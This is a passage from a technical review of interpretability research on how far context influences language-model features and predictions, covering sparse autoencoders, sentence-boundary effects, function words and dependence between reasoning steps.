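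Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the states of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. If each state consists of a part shared by the whole turn and a part that varies independently from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens keeps the shared part and reduces the varying part to a tenth of its size.

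In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. One of the turn-averaged autoencoder's strongest features for that turn represented incorrect answers to digit puzzles. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features for the same turn represented numbers and digits but not the error. The researchers picked their examples to illustrate such differences.

A feature computed from the average of a turn's states can describe the whole turn even if no single state depends on distant tokens. If each state contained information only about its own word, the average would still reveal the topic, because a turn about cars contains many words about cars. Turn-averaged features are therefore useful for describing a passage, but they do not show that the model combined information from across it.

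### The closest existing measurement

No published study appears to have measured influence curves for individual sparse features. The closest measurement comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, who studied layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured how strongly the state points in a feature's direction after the feature has been active. If $\bar p$ is the average strength over all tokens, $p_0$ the average when the feature is active, and $p_\tau$ the average $\tau$ tokens later, the feature's persistence is

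$$R(\tau)=\frac{p_\tau-\bar p}{p_0-\bar p}.$$

A value of 1 means the full increase remains, and 0 means it has disappeared. Persistence varied widely between features and declined more slowly in normal documents than in texts made of sentences from different documents.

A feature can persist across sentences without being influenced by the earlier ones. For example, a football feature may stay active because the next sentence is also about football, even if the model has kept nothing from the previous one. To test for influence, the researchers would have to change the earlier sentence and leave the later one as it is.

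They also trained an autoencoder in which each feature has its own memory. Its stored value $h$ changes with each token's new activation $a$ according to

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,a_t .$$

Training sets a separate decay factor $\lambda$ for each feature. At $\lambda=0.9$, an activation's weight halves in about 7 tokens, and at $\lambda=0.99$ in about 69. Most features had short half-lives, and a few had long ones. The 1% with the longest half-lives were good indicators of a text's subject.

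The long-memory features also helped a classifier detect a malicious instruction up to 350 tokens after it appeared in Gemma-2-2B's input. However, the autoencoder stores past activations outside the language model, so $h$ could retain the information after it has faded from the model's own states. The researchers suggest that the signal came both from this memory and from the same features becoming active again.

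### How to measure one feature's influence curve

The methods described so far are enough to measure a feature's reach directly. The following procedure combines word swaps with replacement of the distant text:

1. Choose 200 positions where the feature is active and 200 where it is inactive, matched so that both groups have the same current tokens. Keep the original punctuation, and use positions more than 1,024 tokens into their texts.
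2. For each position $t$, swap the token at distance $\Delta=0,1,2,4$ and so on up to 1,024. Use five probable replacements at each distance, each a single token, and keep the rest of the text unchanged.
3. Record the change in the feature's activation $f_j(t)$ and in $u_j(t)$, which can change even while the feature is inactive.
4. Divide the average change in activation by $m_j$, the feature's average activation when it is active:

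$$\theta_j(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m_j}\,\operatorname{mean}\bigl|f_j(t)-f_j^{(t-\Delta)}(t)\bigr| .$$

5. Replace everything more than $\Delta$ tokens back with unrelated text, except for the first token, and find the shortest distance at which the feature keeps at least half of its activation.
6. Repeat the measurements of $u_j$ for random directions in the same layer, dividing each by its normal variation across tokens.

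In step 2, this takes 24,000 model runs. Gradients of $u_j(t)$ would give a rough estimate for all distances, even where the feature is inactive, and could help select features for the full test.

Dividing by $m_j$ instead of the value at distance zero keeps the curve usable for features that barely respond to the current token. Active and inactive positions are best plotted separately, because swaps at active positions show which words keep the feature on, while swaps at inactive positions can reveal words that would turn it on.

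Reporting both the average and the share of swaps that switch the feature on or off would reveal rare large effects. With 1,000 swaps at each distance among the active positions, an effect that occurs once in 70 swaps would appear about 14 times, which is enough to detect it but not to measure its frequency precisely.

Step 5 covers features that single swaps would hardly affect because they depend on many words at once, like the neuron for Commonwealth English. The random directions in step 6 show how much of the reach is common to the whole layer. If a feature's curve for $u_j$ looks the same as the curves for the random directions, we learn little about that particular feature from its long tail.

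## Sentences, word types and reasoning steps

An influence curve depends only on how many tokens separate two positions. It doesn't show whether the earlier token is in the current sentence, whether it is a name or a comma, or whether, in a written solution, it belongs to a step that the current line uses. Skrill and Norman-Haignere call a component position-yoked if its response to an earlier word depends only on distance, and structure-yoked if it also changes at linguistic boundaries such as the end of a sentence.

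### A test at sentence boundaries

To distinguish the two, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five randomly chosen 12-word sentences into a 60-word sequence and repeated their word swaps. As before, the text had no punctuation or capital letters, so the models could identify sentence boundaries only from the words. The researchers used only single-token words, because words at the ends of sentences otherwise had slightly more tokens. They also kept the average distance between the old and new embeddings the same at all 60 positions.

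Instead of averaging by distance, they kept a matrix for each unit. The entry $\Theta[j,k]$ is the average absolute change at position $j$ after a swap at position $k$. Their metric compares swaps of two neighbouring words at equal distances:

$$\delta[k]=\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}\Bigl(\Theta[k+d,\,k]-\Theta[k-1+d,\,k-1]\Bigr),$$

where $N=11$, one less than the sentence length. (The printed formula sums over positions before the swap, where a causal model cannot change, so this version follows the description in the text.) If $k$ is the first word of a sentence, the first term stays within that sentence and the second crosses the boundary. A positive $\delta[k]$ then means that influence drops at the boundary.

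Here is a made-up matrix for two sentences of three words each. Within a sentence, influence is 1, 0.6 and 0.4 at distances 0, 1 and 2. Crossing the sentence boundary halves the influence.

| Response at | Swap word 1 | Swap word 2 | Swap word 3 | Swap word 4 | Swap word 5 | Swap word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| Word 2 | 0.60 | 1 | | | | |
| Word 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | | | |
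| Word 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | | |
| Word 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | |
| Word 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

With $N=2$, the value at word 4, where the second sentence starts, is the average of $0.60-0.30$ and $0.40-0.20$, or 0.25. A purely position-yoked unit would have a value of zero there. The same calculation gives −0.10 at word 2 and −0.15 at word 3, because at some distances their influence crosses the boundary and the previous word's does not. The three values add up to zero. In a 12-word sentence, the other 11 words share the negative part, so each of their values is about an eleventh the size of the boundary value.

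In GPT-2, the metric was close to zero except at the boundaries, where its median rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The rise was similar in LLaMA and RoBERTa, while in an untrained GPT-2 the metric stayed near zero in every layer. The near-zero values between boundaries are evidence against the simpler explanation that the first word of a sentence just has an unusually strong influence, which would give the second word a large negative value.

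### Other lengths, phrases and paragraphs

The effect was about the same size for sentences of 8 and 36 words. When Skrill and Norman-Haignere built the sequences from six-word noun phrases instead of sentences, the effect also appeared between the phrases.

Joining random sentences changes the topic at every boundary, which could by itself cause a drop in influence. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 84-word passages from real paragraphs, each with a 12-word sentence in the middle. Influence still dropped at the start and end of that sentence, though somewhat less than between random sentences, so topic changes probably explain only part of the original effect.

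Paragraph boundaries had no larger effect than sentence boundaries in texts that ChatGPT-4 wrote, each with three paragraphs of three 12-word sentences. The topic did not always change clearly between paragraphs, so this is weak evidence that models ignore units larger than a sentence.

### Humans and language models

Liu and Ding looked for the same kind of boundary in predictions, using a task that people can also do. In each test, the model is given 100 words of an article and predicts the next word. The researchers keep the last $w$ words intact and delete the earlier ones, shuffle them or replace them with random words. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions from the altered and intact texts measures how much altering the earlier words changes the prediction.

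They varied $w$ from 1 to 20, and also varied $d$, the number of words between the start of the current sentence and the word to be predicted. Once $w$ reaches $d$, the intact part contains the whole sentence so far. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on English and Chinese articles, the loss fell as $w$ grew, dropped sharply when the intact part reached the start of the sentence, and then levelled off. To separate this drop from the gradual decline, Liu and Ding fitted

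$$w^{-x_1}+d^{-x_2}+x_3$$

to the losses, and compared what remained on either side of the boundary. In most cases, this power law fitted better than a linear or exponential formula. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no boundary effect. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effect hardly changed with size, nor did it change when the researchers extended the text to 1,000 words for the smallest model.

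For the human version, 100 participants continued Chinese articles that stopped ten words into the current sentence. The most recent 8 to 12 words were intact, and the context before them was either intact or random. Like the models, people relied more on the current sentence, but their boundary effect was weaker, and the sharp drop came at nine words, before the window covered the whole sentence. Liu and Ding suggest that people may infer the boundary from the context. But the design yields only about ten answers per article for each window length and condition, so the estimates are noisy and a shift of one word may mean little.

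### The role of punctuation

This boundary effect nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark. When they kept the punctuation but replaced nouns and verbs with random ones, the effect shrank but remained. They conclude that the models depend mainly on explicit markers and much less on syntax or meaning.

Commas had a less consistent effect. In Chinese, a comma before "and", "or" or "but" produced a clear boundary effect in both models. In English, the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. The researchers note that a Chinese comma usually precedes a complete sentence, so it may be a more reliable sign of a boundary.

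These results seem to conflict with the boundary effect that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found with no punctuation at all. There are several possible explanations:

- The word-swap study measured internal units, which may respond to a boundary without much effect on the prediction.
- Most of its tests joined unrelated sentences, and a sudden change of topic can mark a boundary without a full stop. The effect in real paragraphs was smaller.
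- Deleting one mark from otherwise punctuated text is different from deleting them all. After several normal sentences, a missing full stop is evidence that the sentence continues. In text with no punctuation, its absence means nothing, so a model may fall back on syntax.

Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Researchers could compare them by running both measurements on the same natural passages with all punctuation intact, with only the last punctuation mark removed, and with all punctuation removed.

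### Do function words carry context forward?

Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks work as relay points, each absorbing nearby context and passing it on. These tokens are common enough to do this, since 96% to 98% of the other tokens in Wikipedia text are within the assumed range of at least one. However, that range (25 to 60 tokens, depending on the type) comes from the researchers' own uncertain results.

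In their main test, they used line breaks to replace all function words of one type within a given distance before a target word, and recorded how much the target's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words. The table gives the share of distances at which replacing function words lowered the target's probability more than the control did.

| Replaced tokens | GPT-2, smallest version | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
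|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 35% | 38% | 10% |
| Prepositions | 35% | 0% | 76% |
| Punctuation | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Only prepositions in OPT-1.3B fit the idea. Replacing those within 50 tokens lowered the target's probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for content words. But each longer window includes the shorter ones, and replacing only the prepositions within 5 tokens lowered the probability by 0.064. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from the nearest 5 tokens, where a model would not need a relay. Repeated runs of the same test also differed by up to a factor of two. The line breaks may themselves act as boundaries, although the comparison with the control partly corrects for this.

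A full stop can change how much earlier sentences contribute without making the next word more predictable, so the low figures for punctuation do not contradict Liu and Ding.

In another test, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between neighbouring content words, as a rough substitute for clause boundaries. They report that this reduced the decline in prediction quality, mainly at 40 to 80 tokens. In GPT-2, though, the commas still lowered the target's probability at 80 tokens, by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random content words. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, commas at 50 tokens moved the target up by an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 for random words. An average shift this large must come largely from targets that the model considered very unlikely. The random words were also inserted at random positions, so the comparison doesn't separate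 the effect of token type from that of position.

The added attention to function words described earlier did not consistently improve performance. It should have helped if these words pass context forward when later tokens attend to them. The largest significant gain was 2.8 percentage points, in OPT-1.3B, and the largest loss was 5 points, in the two runs of LLaMA-3.2-3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. The results are compatible with this view, but the test was too weak to establish it.

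### Dependence between steps of written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the natural unit of distance for them is a step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for measuring how much each step depends on each earlier one. The method keeps the written text fixed, prevents all later tokens from attending to one sentence in every layer and head, and measures how much the predictions for each later sentence change.

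This blocks every internal route from the hidden sentence, including relay, because no later position can receive information from it. But if a later sentence repeats the hidden result, the model can still use it from there. The method therefore measures how much a model depends on the original wording of a step, given everything it generated afterwards.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied the method to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from three stages of training after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The texts were 202 written solutions to 101 addition problems with four or six digits. Each heading, bullet point or sentence counted as a step. The dependence of step $j$ on step $i$ is

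$$D(i\to j)=\frac1{|T_j|}\sum_{t\in T_j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_t\,\Vert\,p_t^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $T_j$ contains the tokens of step $j$, $p_t$ is the normal prediction and $p_t^{(i)}$ the prediction with step $i$ hidden.

| Training stage | Next step (nats) | 11 or more steps later (nats) | Distant as a share of next step | Distant pairs at or above 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.751 | 0.011 | 1.5% | 17.3% |
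| Preference training | 1.315 | 0.019 | 1.4% | 24.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.424 | 0.022 | 1.5% | 26.1% |

Dependence falls steeply with distance, but up to a quarter of the distant pairs still exceed the threshold. Dalton notes that the two later versions retain larger effects at long distances. They are also more sensitive to the immediately preceding step, by about the same factor. Measured relative to the effect on the next step, the decline is almost identical in all three versions, so the later training seems to have made the model more sensitive to its written steps at every distance without slowing the decline with distance.

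The threshold of 0.01 nats is low, less than 2% of the average effect on the next step. An average solution has about 28 steps, with 27 neighbouring pairs and 153 pairs at least 11 steps apart. Together, the distant pairs have less than a tenth of the total effect of the neighbouring pairs. Column-by-column addition also favours short distances, because each column depends only on its own digits and the carry from the column before. The curve might be different for a proof that returns to an early lemma.

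Hiding one step at a time can also miss dependence on information that appears twice. Dalton let the model write new continuations while a step stayed hidden. Hiding the step that adds a carry disrupted the corresponding digit little more than hiding a random step. When both that step and the preceding one were hidden, the final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when a random pair of steps was hidden. The sample was small, and other digits changed too, so the loss of the carry may not explain the whole drop.

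A reasoning step's influence on later text depends on its type as well as its distance. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues studied the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten difficult maths problems. Some attention heads, mostly in later layers, concentrated on a few sentences, even when the researchers counted only attention from at least four sentences away. Those sentences usually stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and seldom contained calculations. The researchers also let the model continue 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. Plans and expressions of doubt changed the final answer more than calculations did.

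This resampling also checks the suppression method, since it includes effects that pass through changes in the later text. The two measures of dependence between sentences had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement was likely because resampling is noisy and measures something partly different, but the agreement is weakest at longer distances.

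In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared such measurements with the logical links between reasoning steps. They labelled these links in 1,260 solutions from five models, mostly with the help of other language models, and found that a step typically builds on only one or two earlier ones. The measured dependencies did not reflect these links. One likely reason is that neighbouring steps affect each other's wording and format even when neither follows from the other. A premise from far back may also have little measured effect if the model has since restated it.
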